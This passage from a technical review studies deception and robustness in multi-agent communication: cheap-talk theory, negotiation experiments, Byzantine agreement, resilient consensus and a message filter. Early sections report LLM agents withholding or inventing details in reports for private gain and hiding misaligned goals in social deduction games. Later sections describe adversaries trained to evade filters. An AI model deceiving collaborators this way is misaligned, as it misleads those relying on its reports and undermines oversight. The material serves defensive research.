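Later work found similar behaviour in quite different systems, which suggests that misleading messages can also arise without a gradient through the receivers. In *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal*, Pittaras (2022) built a game in which self-interested agents cooperate and communicate but can profit from betraying one another. In preliminary experiments, betrayal emerged and deceptive agents did better than honest ones. A classifier using features of the agents' behaviour detected betrayal better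 than probabilistic baselines did.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave private payoffs to agents built on large language models. An agent with privileged information sometimes withheld, distorted or invented details in its report to improve its own result, and the agents downstream acted on the report as if nothing were wrong. These agents had a role, an incentive and a general ability to plan, but nobody had trained them on the effect of their messages. When nothing in the environment enforced them, warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop agents from exploiting one another.

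*Even More Deception* (2026) studied language-model agents in social deduction games, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is on whose side. Giving agents misaligned objectives significantly changed their strategies and the games' outcomes, but the misalignment was hard to detect from what the agents said in public, even though their messages were in plain words rather than vectors of learned numbers.

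## When conflicting interests make messages unreliable

In the coverage experiment, the self-interested agent benefited from false messages while its teammates' policies were frozen, but lost that advantage once they could adapt. A much older model from economics helps explain both results. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much a receiver can learn from a sender that knows more but wants something slightly different.

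Messages in their model are *cheap talk*. Sending one doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot verify it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches cheap talk in game theory with a costless differentiable channel in reinforcement learning. The coverage experiment had such a channel, since messages affected rewards only through the receivers' actions.

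### A sender that prefers a slightly higher action

In the simplest version of the game, the state $\omega$ is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees $\omega$ and sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action *a*. Their payoffs are

$$U_R = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2 .$$

The receiver does best with $a = \omega$ and the sender with $a = \omega + b$, so the bias $b$ measures the conflict between them. In a coverage task, $\omega$ might be the share of an area that the team has already covered, and $a$ might be the receiver's estimate of that share. A sender that wants to keep the area for itself would want the estimate to be too high.

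If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would report $\omega + b$ and get exactly the action it wanted. A receiver that noticed would subtract $b$ from every report, the sender would start adding $2b$, and so on. The receiver therefore can't rely on exact reports, though vaguer ones can still be reliable.

Crawford and Sobel looked for *equilibria*, pairs of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. They proved that in equilibrium the sender always divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval $\omega$ lies in. For the payoffs above, the intervals follow from a short calculation. Call the boundaries $t_0 = 0, t_1, \dots, t_N = 1$. A receiver that knows only that $\omega$ lies between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$ does best to choose the midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly $t_i$ must be indifferent between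 the messages for the two adjoining intervals, because otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its preferred action $t_i + b$ therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad t_{i+1}-t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b .$$

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has length $\ell$, the *N* lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ must be positive, an equilibrium with *N* intervals exists only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. The largest *N* that satisfies this gives the most informative equilibrium.

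For *b* = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the length of each later interval exceeds the previous one by 1/5.

| Message | States | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

A sender at the boundary 2/15 would like the action 11/60. The low message leads to 4/60 and the middle one to 18/60, each 7/60 away from that. The low interval is the narrowest because this sender is tempted only to exaggerate upwards. A low report goes against that temptation, so it can be more precise and still be credible.

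*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that uses this game to compare the honesty of language models, gives formulas for the average losses. The receiver's loss is one twelfth of the sum of the cubed interval lengths, and the sender's is $b^2$ higher. With three intervals, the receiver loses about 0.016 and the sender about 0.018, compared with 0.083 and 0.086 if the receiver learns nothing. Complete honesty would reduce the losses to 0 and 0.0025, but it can't last because a sender whose exact reports were believed would gain by inflating them.

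An equilibrium with two intervals requires *b* < 1/4, because the lower interval shrinks to zero length at *b* = 1/4. When *b* is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is *babbling*, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. This is an equilibrium because a sender that is ignored has no reason to send informative messages, and a receiver has no reason to listen to uninformative ones. Babbling is an equilibrium at every value of *b*, including zero, so agents with identical interests can also fail to communicate.

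### When deception lasts

The receiver in these equilibria learns less than it would like, but it isn't deceived, because it knows how the sender chooses its messages and draws the right conclusion from each. Deception can last only if the receiver can't correct for the sender's strategy in this way, or if it still gains on average by listening even though some messages are false.

The frozen team, like the receiver that takes every report at face value, could not adjust. How much such a receiver loses depends on the sender's aims. If the sender adds *b* to every report (and the game allows reports above 1), the receiver loses $b^2$. When *b* is below about 0.29, that is less than the 1/12 it would lose by ignoring the sender. At *b* = 1/20, it even does better than in the three-interval equilibrium. But the frozen team in the coverage experiment would have done better by ignoring the self-interested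 agent's messages.

Now suppose the receiver can adjust. It is a robot choosing between two rooms, only one of which still needs searching, and each is equally likely to be that room. One of its five teammates, picked at random, tells it which room to search. Four are honest, but the fifth always names the wrong room so that it can search the right one itself. The robot can't tell the five apart.

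The robot picks the right room 80% of the time if it follows the advice and 50% of the time if it ignores it. It therefore keeps following the advice even if it knows that one teammate in five lies, and the liar succeeds whenever its turn comes. Neither can do better by changing its own policy, so the lying can go on indefinitely. If the robot could recognise the liar, it would search the room the liar had not named. The liar would then start telling the truth and the robot would follow it again, so the only stable outcome is for the robot to learn nothing from the liar's messages. In this example, deception lasts because the liar is anonymous and most of the team is honest.

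The self-interested agent in the coverage experiment lost its advantage when the rest of the team adapted, which fits the theory if the team had learned to recognise that agent. But the two sides adapted in turn, so the experiment did not test equilibrium. Learned policies also may never reach an equilibrium.

The coverage task also had several senders and many moves. Other agents' reports can contradict a lie, and a receiver may later enter the area a sender described and check the report. But receivers in a graph network get sums of messages, so they may be unable to discount one sender without discounting the rest. Repeated exchanges can encourage honesty if agents remember who misled them, but they also let a sender build trust and then exploit it. Crawford and Sobel's model has a single exchange and none of these features, so a limit calculated from it, such as *b* = 1/4, doesn't carry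 over to robot teams.

### Three claims about conflict and deception

Conflict can permit deception without making it profitable, and training may not find a deception even when it is profitable. Conflict permits deception if the sender would sometimes gain from a false belief that the receiver cannot check. In Crawford and Sobel's game, this is true at both *b* = 1/20 and *b* = 1/2. Deception is profitable only if the receiver also acts on the messages, and at *b* = 1/2 a receiver that adjusts will ignore them. Whether training finds a profitable deception depends on the learning method and the starting point, so it has to be tested by experiment.

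In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each pool held 0 to 5 of each item, and each agent privately valued each item at 0 to 10. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. The limit varied randomly between 4 and 10 turns, because if the agents knew which turn was last, one could wait for it and make an offer the other had to accept.

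Agents could communicate through their proposals, which were binding, or through strings of arbitrary symbols, which were nonbinding "cheap talk". When agents could send only symbols, their proposals still decided who got what, but neither agent could see the other's. In some runs each agent received only its own reward, and in others both received the sum of the two rewards.

Self-interested agents obtained 75% of the highest possible joint reward when they could exchange only symbols, and 77% when they could not communicate. The spread between games was about 22 points in both cases, so the symbols made no visible difference. When the agents could also see each other's proposals, they obtained 87%. Agents that shared their rewards obtained 99% with symbols and 95% without communication.

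Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from their messages. For self-interested pairs, it was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% by chance. In pairs that shared rewards, the second agent became the speaker, and the classifier predicted its values correctly 81% of the time. The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol. Although they had reasons to mislead each other, their symbols never acquired a meaning that either agent could use to do so.

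Cao and colleagues concluded that agents need to cooperate for a language to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theory, since a sender with a bias of 1/20 can still tell the receiver which of three intervals contains the true value. Even so, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, grouped Cao and colleagues' experiment with similar negative results for self-interested agents in social dilemmas.

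In another experiment with the negotiation game, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial (with shared rewards), and in some runs told it which partner it was facing. In a community with one prosocial member, a self-interested agent that went first and negotiated through proposals got 81% of its achievable reward from that member when partners were anonymous and 96% when it could identify them. Identifying partners therefore also helps an exploiter, because it can tell whom to exploit.

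### Experiments with graded conflict

Cao and colleagues compared only self-interest and fully shared rewards. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) varied the degree of conflict in steps. The sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the targets are a fixed angle apart. The sender sends a message, the receiver chooses a point, and each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. At 0° their interests are identical, and at 180° any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

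Agents trained with standard methods communicated when their interests partly conflicted. They communicated less as the angle between their targets grew, and at 120° they conveyed a negligible amount of information. A rough calculation suggests why. A receiver with no information ends up on average 90° from each target. A receiver with full information goes to its own target, so its distance from the sender's target equals the angle between the two targets. An honest sender therefore gains if that angle is below 90° and loses if it is above.

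Noukhovitch and colleagues also separated communication from manipulation, in which the sender influences the receiver in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. A measure that records only whether messages change the receiver's actions would count both as success. When they reran the negotiation game with one agent hiding its proposals, self-interested agents did learn to communicate. They concluded that communication emerges only if both sides benefit. That conclusion concerns agents that start without a language, whereas the frozen team in the coverage experiment already had one.

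In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two learning agents play Crawford and Sobel's game to compare the outcome with the theory. They used 6 states and 11 actions, and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels from 0 to 0.5. The sender and receiver each kept a table of estimated payoffs, usually chose the option with the highest estimate, and experimented less as training went on.

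Every simulation settled, most of them very close to an equilibrium. The sender conveyed less as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs ended up in either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium. The limit is 0.3 instead of 1/4 because this version has only a few separate states. In the main experiments, the receiver never did worse than if it had ignored the sender.

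The exception was a variation in which low states were more likely than high ones. There the receiver did worse than under babbling and the sender did better. In theory this should not happen to a receiver that adjusts, because it can always ignore the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions. If the result holds up, a sender can sometimes exploit a receiver that is still learning.

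### Receivers that learn faster or slower

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a sender that learns from its payoffs by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each message in each state. The receiver has a large advantage because it knows the sender's current policy at every step and responds to it optimally.

With 21 states and any bias above 1/40, they proved that the sender's policy cannot settle at any equilibrium, provided its remaining random choices are rare enough. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the messages kept changing in a cycle. The highest states shared a message. In lower states, the sender learned to use the message of a higher state, the receiver reinterpreted it, and the abandoned message became available for other states. The sender constantly exaggerated, but the receiver kept track of what each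 message currently meant and learned almost the exact state. Both did better than in the best equilibrium, which makes sense because near-complete honesty benefits both.

So false-looking messages need not deceive anyone, provided that the receiver keeps up with the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a receiver that lags behind would learn less. The sender would be optimising against outdated behaviour, and its messages might become more and more extreme until communication collapsed. A frozen team is the extreme case of a lagging receiver because it does not adapt at all.

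Senders can also exaggerate when there is no conflict of interest. When Calvano and colleagues set the bias to zero, the agents got past babbling in all 1,000 simulations and achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit, but never all of it. The sender sometimes sends random messages in order to learn, so the receiver responds to reports of extreme states with actions closer to the middle. The sender then learns to exaggerate to compensate. An engineer who finds exaggerated messages in a trained team therefore can't conclude that some member has conflicting interests.

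There is still little direct evidence about learned deception. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of how agents develop languages, found only one study in which agents competed for rewards without any common goal. The experiments described here mostly test whether honest communication appears when interests conflict, not whether an agent trained to lie can exploit communication that already works.

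There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that training will find a given equilibrium just because the game allows it. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) proved that even approximating the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard when there are finitely many states and actions, so no known algorithm solves every such game in reasonable time as the game grows. This is a worst-case result, and they also found efficient algorithms for games with a fixed number of states and for games where the receiver has only two actions. But a sender facing a frozen team doesn't need to find an equilibrium, because its teammates' responses are a fixed part of the environment and it faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

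## Agreement protocols that tolerate a limited number of false reports

Some rules for combining reports limit the damage a sender can do, whatever it has learned, as long as no more than a fixed number of agents send false reports. These rules are older than learned communication and need no training, and their guarantees are mathematically proven. But they address how honest agents can agree on a common value or plan, which is a narrower problem than most learned teams face.

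### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. The generals represent processors in a computer system, some of which may fail and send conflicting data to the others. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. In any solution, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

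If every general has something to report, the group can run the procedure once per general, with that general as commander. All loyal generals then hold the same list of reports and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote or a median.

Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of them is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore always make the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

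The result extends to larger groups, where coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Suppose a procedure let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of *m* generals. A single traitor among the three would control only *m* parts, so the procedure would still work. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. Lamport and colleagues also showed that the limit stays the same if the lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

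With four generals and one traitor, two rounds of messages are enough for the loyal generals to agree. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each takes the majority of the three versions he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two correct versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

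This takes 9 messages for one order. With seven generals, two of them traitors, the generalized procedure takes 156 messages, because the lieutenants must also pass on what they heard from one another. If each of the seven has something to report, the total is 1,092.

Signatures remove the need for 3*m* + 1 generals. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that he is a traitor and apply the same fallback rule. The procedure then works for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can reach one another through a chain of loyal generals.

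These protocols ensure that working processors agree on a report, but not that the report is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty input device supplies a meaningless value, their procedures only ensure that all working processors use that same value. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. A robot team would likewise need several robots that can observe the same thing.

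### Discarding the extremes

The generals must be able to relay messages across the whole group. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a much cheaper rule for agents that hear only their neighbours in a communication graph. The rule is called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. Each agent holds a number, such as a temperature reading or a proposed heading, and at every step it does the following:

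1. It collects its neighbours' numbers and sorts them.
2. Among those above its own number, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the *F* lowest of those below.
3. It moves to an average of its own number and whatever is left.

The designer chooses *F*, the number of non-cooperative agents the team should withstand. Suppose *F* = 1 and an agent whose value is 5 receives 4, 5, 6 and 100 from its neighbors. It discards the highest value received, 100, and the lowest, 4, then averages the other two with its own to get (5 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5.33. A plain average of all five numbers would be 24.

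A less extreme false number may survive the trimming, but it can't move an honest agent outside the range of the honest agents' numbers. If a false number above the agent's own survives, the agent must have discarded *F* numbers at least as high. At most *F* agents are non-cooperative and one of them sent the surviving number, so at least one of the discarded numbers came from an honest agent. The false number is therefore no higher than an honest one. The same argument works for low numbers, and it holds for any graph.

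Plain averaging offers no such protection, because a single agent that never changes its number can eventually bring all the others to it. In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues with 14 agents, the one with the most links misbehaved. With plain averaging, it drove the others' numbers outside their initial range and kept them from agreeing. With W-MSR, the others agreed on a number within that range. The misbehaving agent could still choose that number, anywhere between 0 and 1, by starting with it and never changing it. LeBlanc and colleagues accept this because they designed the rule for cases where any value in the honest agents' range will do. If honest sensors disagree widely, a liar can choose from a wide range of results.

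### Why a well-connected graph can still fail

Staying within the honest range doesn't ensure agreement, which depends on the graph. Engineers usually measure a graph's resilience by its connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. For algorithms that use knowledge of the whole network, a connectivity of 2*F* + 1 is enough when every agent must send the same message to all its neighbours. W-MSR can fail to reach agreement at that connectivity even if all the agents are honest.

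In one example, six honest agents form two groups of three. Each agent can talk to the other two members of its group and to one partner in the other group. The network's connectivity is 3, which is 2*F* + 1 for *F* = 1. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 1. Each agent in the first group hears 0, 0 and 1, discards the 1 as an extreme value and stays at 0. Each agent in the second group discards the only 0 it hears and stays at 1, so the two groups never agree.

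Adding one link between an agent in the first group and an agent in the second other than its partner leaves the connectivity at 3. But the agent in the first group now hears 0, 0, 1 and 1, discards only one of the 1s, and moves to 0.25. The others in its group can then move away from 0 too.

Agreement depends on whether enough agents hear directly from enough outsiders. LeBlanc and colleagues call a graph *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside its own group. The six agents with nine links form a graph that is not 2-robust, because no agent in either group of three has two neighbours outside its own group.

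This condition leaves a gap, because the one agent with enough outside neighbours may be the liar. A graph is (*r*, *s*)-robust if every pair of groups meets at least one of these conditions:

- all agents in the first group have at least *r* neighbours outside it;
- all agents in the second group have at least *r* neighbours outside it;
- at least *s* agents in the two groups together have at least *r* neighbours outside their own group.

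LeBlanc and colleagues proved that if at most *F* agents misbehave and each must send the same number to all its neighbours, W-MSR guarantees agreement exactly when the graph is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust. The six agents with ten links meet this condition for *F* = 1, so they can withstand one liar in any position.

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) checks this theorem with the proof assistant Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The theorem held, but the paper had to fill in missing steps and correct an imprecision in the theorem's statement. The check covers only graphs that don't change over time.

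A liar that can tell different neighbours different things is more dangerous. The graph that remains after removing the non-cooperative agents must then itself be (*F* + 1)-robust. A fully connected group of *N* honest agents is *N*/2-robust, rounded up, so *N* must be at least 2*F* + 1 and the whole team at least 3*F* + 1, which is the generals' limit. If liars must broadcast the same number to everyone, a team of 2*F* + 1 is enough. Three robots on a shared radio channel can therefore withstand one liar, while robots that exchange private messages would need a team of four.

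Robustness is hard to check. For 14 agents there are about 2.4 million pairs of groups to examine, and the number roughly triples with each additional agent. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) notes that verifying the graph properties that earlier methods rely on is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can check them efficiently for every large graph.

Building a robust graph is easier than checking whether an existing graph is robust. A designer can start with a small, fully connected team and give each new agent incoming links from at least 2*F* + 1 existing members. Moving robots can't keep fixed links, but the graph needs to be robust only at regular intervals. In a second simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine out of every ten steps, and the honest agents still agreed, but more slowly.

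### Agreement among as many agents as the task needs

Many tasks don't require everybody to agree. If two robots can lift a crate, the rest of the team can do something else, but one robot lifting alone might drop it. *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, 1983) relaxed the original conditions and found approximate solutions for groups in which a third or more of the members are faulty. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) relaxed them differently to suit learned teams, in a version called the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem.

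There are *n* honest agents, *t* attackers and a task that takes at least *k* honest agents. Each honest agent is either willing or unwilling to act. In a hunting game, for instance, an agent might be willing because it is close to the prey. The number of willing agents that finally act must be either zero or at least *k*. If all *n* honest agents are willing, at least *k* must act.

A single round of voting isn't enough. Suppose there are five honest agents and one attacker, the task requires three agents, and an agent acts if it counts at least four yes votes, including its own. If three honest agents are willing, the attacker can vote yes to one of them and no to the other two. The first then counts four yes votes and acts alone. Raising the threshold to five creates the same problem when four honest agents are willing.

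Mao and colleagues therefore use several rounds of voting. A shared source of random numbers sets the number of rounds and reveals which round is last only when that round arrives. In each earlier round, a willing agent stays in only if it counts at least *k* + *t* votes, and an agent that drops out can't return. In the last round, the remaining agents act if they count at least *k* votes.

In the example, willing agents now need four votes to stay in and three to act. If four honest agents are willing, they have enough votes without the attacker, so they all act. If three are willing, they depend on the attacker's vote. The attacker can keep all three in, or make one drop out by withholding its vote from that agent. The remaining two then have at most three votes, including the attacker's, so they drop out in the next round unless the decision comes first. If it does, they act with one agent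 fewer than needed. The attacker gets one chance to cause this and must guess when the decision will come.

The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. Mao and colleagues allowed at most five rounds in their experiments, so this bound could not be lower than 20%, which is a weak formal guarantee. Although the protocol protects the team against acting with too few members, the attacker can still block the task whenever at least *k* but fewer than *k* + *t* honest agents are willing.

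To use the protocol in a learned team, Mao and colleagues gave each agent an extra action, "propose to act together". The agents learned how to move and when to propose, and the protocol decided whether the willing ones went ahead. After training, the experimenters froze the team and trained attackers to do as much damage as possible through their messages. The table gives performance under attack as a percentage of the same method's performance without attackers. A dash means that training did not succeed.

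| Task | Honest agents | Attackers | Needed to act | IBGP protocol | AME | ADMAC | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, one prey | 4 | 1 | 2 | 96.1% | 62.4% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Hunting, two prey | 5 | 1 | 2 | 97.9% | 42.6% | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Hunting, four prey | 20 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 79.3% | – | 0% |
| Hunting, one prey | 20 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 54.1% | 16.5% |
| Hallway | 3 | 1 | 2 | 96.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
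| Hallway | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 13.1% | 7.4% | – |
| StarCraft, banelings | 4 | 1 | 3 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| StarCraft, zealots | 3 | 1 | 2 | 51.5% | – | – | 6.2% |

AME takes a majority vote over learned actions, and ADMAC uses examples of attacks to learn how reliable messages are. In repeated training, the team and the attackers take turns training. In the hallway task, several agents must reach the end at the same time, and in the StarCraft tasks, they must attack an enemy together.

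The zealots did worst because the enemy shoots them from a distance while they wait to strike. The attacker can block the strike unless all three are ready.

The comparison favours the protocol because every task has the form the protocol was designed for. Mao and colleagues also had to rewrite AME for these tasks because its published code was for a different kind of action. They say their protocol works only when agents have a specific target to agree on.

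They also report that the protocol can work when nearly half the team are attackers, compared with a third for the original problem. The experiments did not test this, since attackers were never more than a quarter of the team. In all eight tasks, the honest agents could in principle have used the 1982 procedure to agree on who was willing and then counted the votes. That would have taken more messages, but it would not have required a shared source of random numbers, and the attacker could not have won by guessing.

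The safety margin of *t* extra votes can also lower the team's score. In a test against random attackers, a team with no margin scored 0.460 in one setting and a team with a margin of two votes scored 0.162. In another setting, the team with no margin scored 0.433 and the team with a margin of two scored 0.461. The best margin therefore depends on the attackers, and the team doesn't know in advance who they are or how they will behave.

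### When honest reports should differ

Agreement rules suit quantities that should be the same for every agent, such as a meeting point, a flock's heading or an estimate of how good an action is. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, agents exchange estimates of action values while they learn, and a filter on these estimates lets them converge to the optimal values even if an attacker corrupts messages on the links between them. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers actor-critic training under the same kind of attack and tests its method on a task in which agents move into formation. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents that filter one another's answers are robust.

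In the coverage experiment, by contrast, the robots' reports were useful because they differed. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* gives this as the main difference between its problem and robust consensus, where agents try to agree on specific global values.

Suppose five honest robots search a building and only one can see a survivor. It holds a 1 and the others hold a 0. With *F* = 1, each of the others discards the 1 and stays at 0. The robot that saw the survivor hears four 0s, discards one and moves to 0.25. After a few more steps, the team agrees that there is almost certainly no survivor. This outcome satisfies the rule's theorem, because the robots have agreed on a value within the range of their honest reports.

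Learned messages are lists of numbers, and trimming each position separately can also destroy their meaning, which can hurt a team even when every member is honest. Suppose three honest robots recommend three different rooms by sending (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median in each position is 0, so the combined message recommends no room.

The protocol of Mao and colleagues has a similar limit. They used it in a simulated sensor network to spread the position of a moving target, and the sensors tracked the target correctly. But their proof assumes at most one attacker in any neighbourhood and at least two neighbouring sensors that see the target. If only one sensor sees the target, its report falls short of the two votes required. A rule that only counts or compares reports can't distinguish a true sighting by a single sensor from one invented by an attacker, so it can't ignore the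 false report without also ignoring the true one.

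## A filter that checks whether neighbours' messages fit together

If three robots look into a room and report it empty, a fourth robot's report of a survivor there is probably false. But the three robots' reports are no evidence against a survivor in a room that only the fourth can see. Trimming and voting rules treat the lone report as suspect in both cases.

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok built a filter on this idea in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*. Nearby agents see related things, so a false report tends to clash with honest ones. Each receiver estimates the probability that each neighbour is truthful, given everyone's messages and positions, and multiplies the neighbour's message by that probability. The filter learns only from honest agents. Mitchell and colleagues assume that the designer has no examples of bad behaviour and that the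 bad agents are anonymous.

### Four adversaries with different knowledge

A designer who can't foresee what an attacker wants can still consider how much it knows. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish four types.

| Type | What it knows | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Nothing that it uses | Wrong messages that serve no goal |
| Naive | The team's encoder and policy, and how the team normally combines messages | Messages optimised for its goal, with no attempt to avoid detection |
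| Cautious | The same, and that there may be a filter, but not how it works | Optimised messages that stay within the range of normal ones |
| Omniscient | Everything, including the filter | Messages optimised directly against the filter |

The types are not defined by the adversary's aims, so a naive adversary may be self-interested or malicious. An omniscient adversary is an adaptive attacker because its training accounts for the team's actual defence.

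An omniscient adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to, so no filter that accepts honest teams' messages can catch every such adversary. But a message that passes because it is nearly true does little harm. Mitchell and colleagues therefore judge a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it.

### How the filter learns what to expect

The messages come from a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an agent's observation into a few numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the observation from them. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the agent sends these as its message. The standard deviations indicate how uncertain the encoding is.

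In most of the systems described so far, training shaped messages by their effect on rewards. This encoder learns only to describe observations, so an agent can't use its messages to announce a plan. Receivers can still infer much of what a cooperative neighbour will do, because they share its policy. They can also check whether a message is believable, since every honest message describes an observation.

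An ordinary variational autoencoder treats each observation as independent of all others. Mitchell and colleagues replaced this assumption with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Here the function assigns to every position the numbers that an agent there would produce. For any particular group of agents, this gives a joint normal distribution,

$$P(\mathbf{Z}\mid\mathbf{X}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{0},\,K(\mathbf{X})\big),$$

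where $\mathbf{Z}$ contains the numbers of all the agents in a neighbourhood, $\mathbf{X}$ their positions and $K(\mathbf{X})$ the covariances between them. A small network, the *kernel function*, computes these covariances from the agents' relative positions. It can learn, for instance, that the numbers of two adjacent agents are strongly correlated and those of two distant agents hardly at all.

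Training minimises the decoder's reconstruction errors plus a penalty for messages that differ from what the Gaussian process predicts. The kernel trains on pairs of agents, so in larger groups it can produce correlations that are possible for each pair but impossible together. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C can't have a correlation of −0.9. The kernel sometimes produced such contradictions early in training, but almost never after it had converged.

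### From hypotheses to a confidence weight

The receiver considers three explanations for each agent's message:

- Truth. The agent observed its actual surroundings, so its numbers correlate with those of other truthful agents as the Gaussian process predicts.
- A plausible lie. The message describes a scene that an agent could encounter somewhere, but not the one around this agent. The numbers look normal but have no correlation with anyone else's.
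- An implausible lie. The message describes something that no agent would normally see. The model spreads the numbers evenly over a very wide range.

A hypothesis *h* assigns one of these explanations to every agent in the neighbourhood. With six agents and at most one liar, there are 13 hypotheses: everyone is truthful, or one of the six is telling one of the two kinds of lie. Each hypothesis gets the score

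$$L_h = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\mathbf{Z})\,\|\,P(\mathbf{Z}\mid\mathbf{X},h)\big).$$

Here, $Q(\mathbf{Z})$ is the distribution the messages describe, and $P(\mathbf{Z}\mid\mathbf{X},h)$ is the distribution the hypothesis predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more, so hypotheses that fit the messages better have scores closer to zero.

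The score approximates the log-likelihood of the agents' observations, which the receiver can't calculate from the messages alone. This works if the approximation error is about the same for every hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues think this assumption is least likely to hold for implausible lies, although in practice the filter labelled extreme messages correctly.

Bayes' rule combines the scores with the prior probabilities $P(h)$:

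$$P(h\mid\text{messages}) = \frac{P(h)\,e^{L_h}}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,e^{L_{h'}}}.$$

(The published equation has the exponential of a sum in the denominator instead of a sum of exponentials. This is presumably a misprint, because the results would not add up to 1.) The *confidence weight* $c_i(j)$ that receiver *i* gives to neighbour *j* is the total probability of all hypotheses in which *j* is truthful. It enters the aggregation step as follows:

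$$\mathbf{f}_i = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{h}_0(\mathbf{z}_i) + \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{N}_i||\mathcal{N}_j|}}\;\mathbf{h}_1(\mathbf{z}_j)\right).$$

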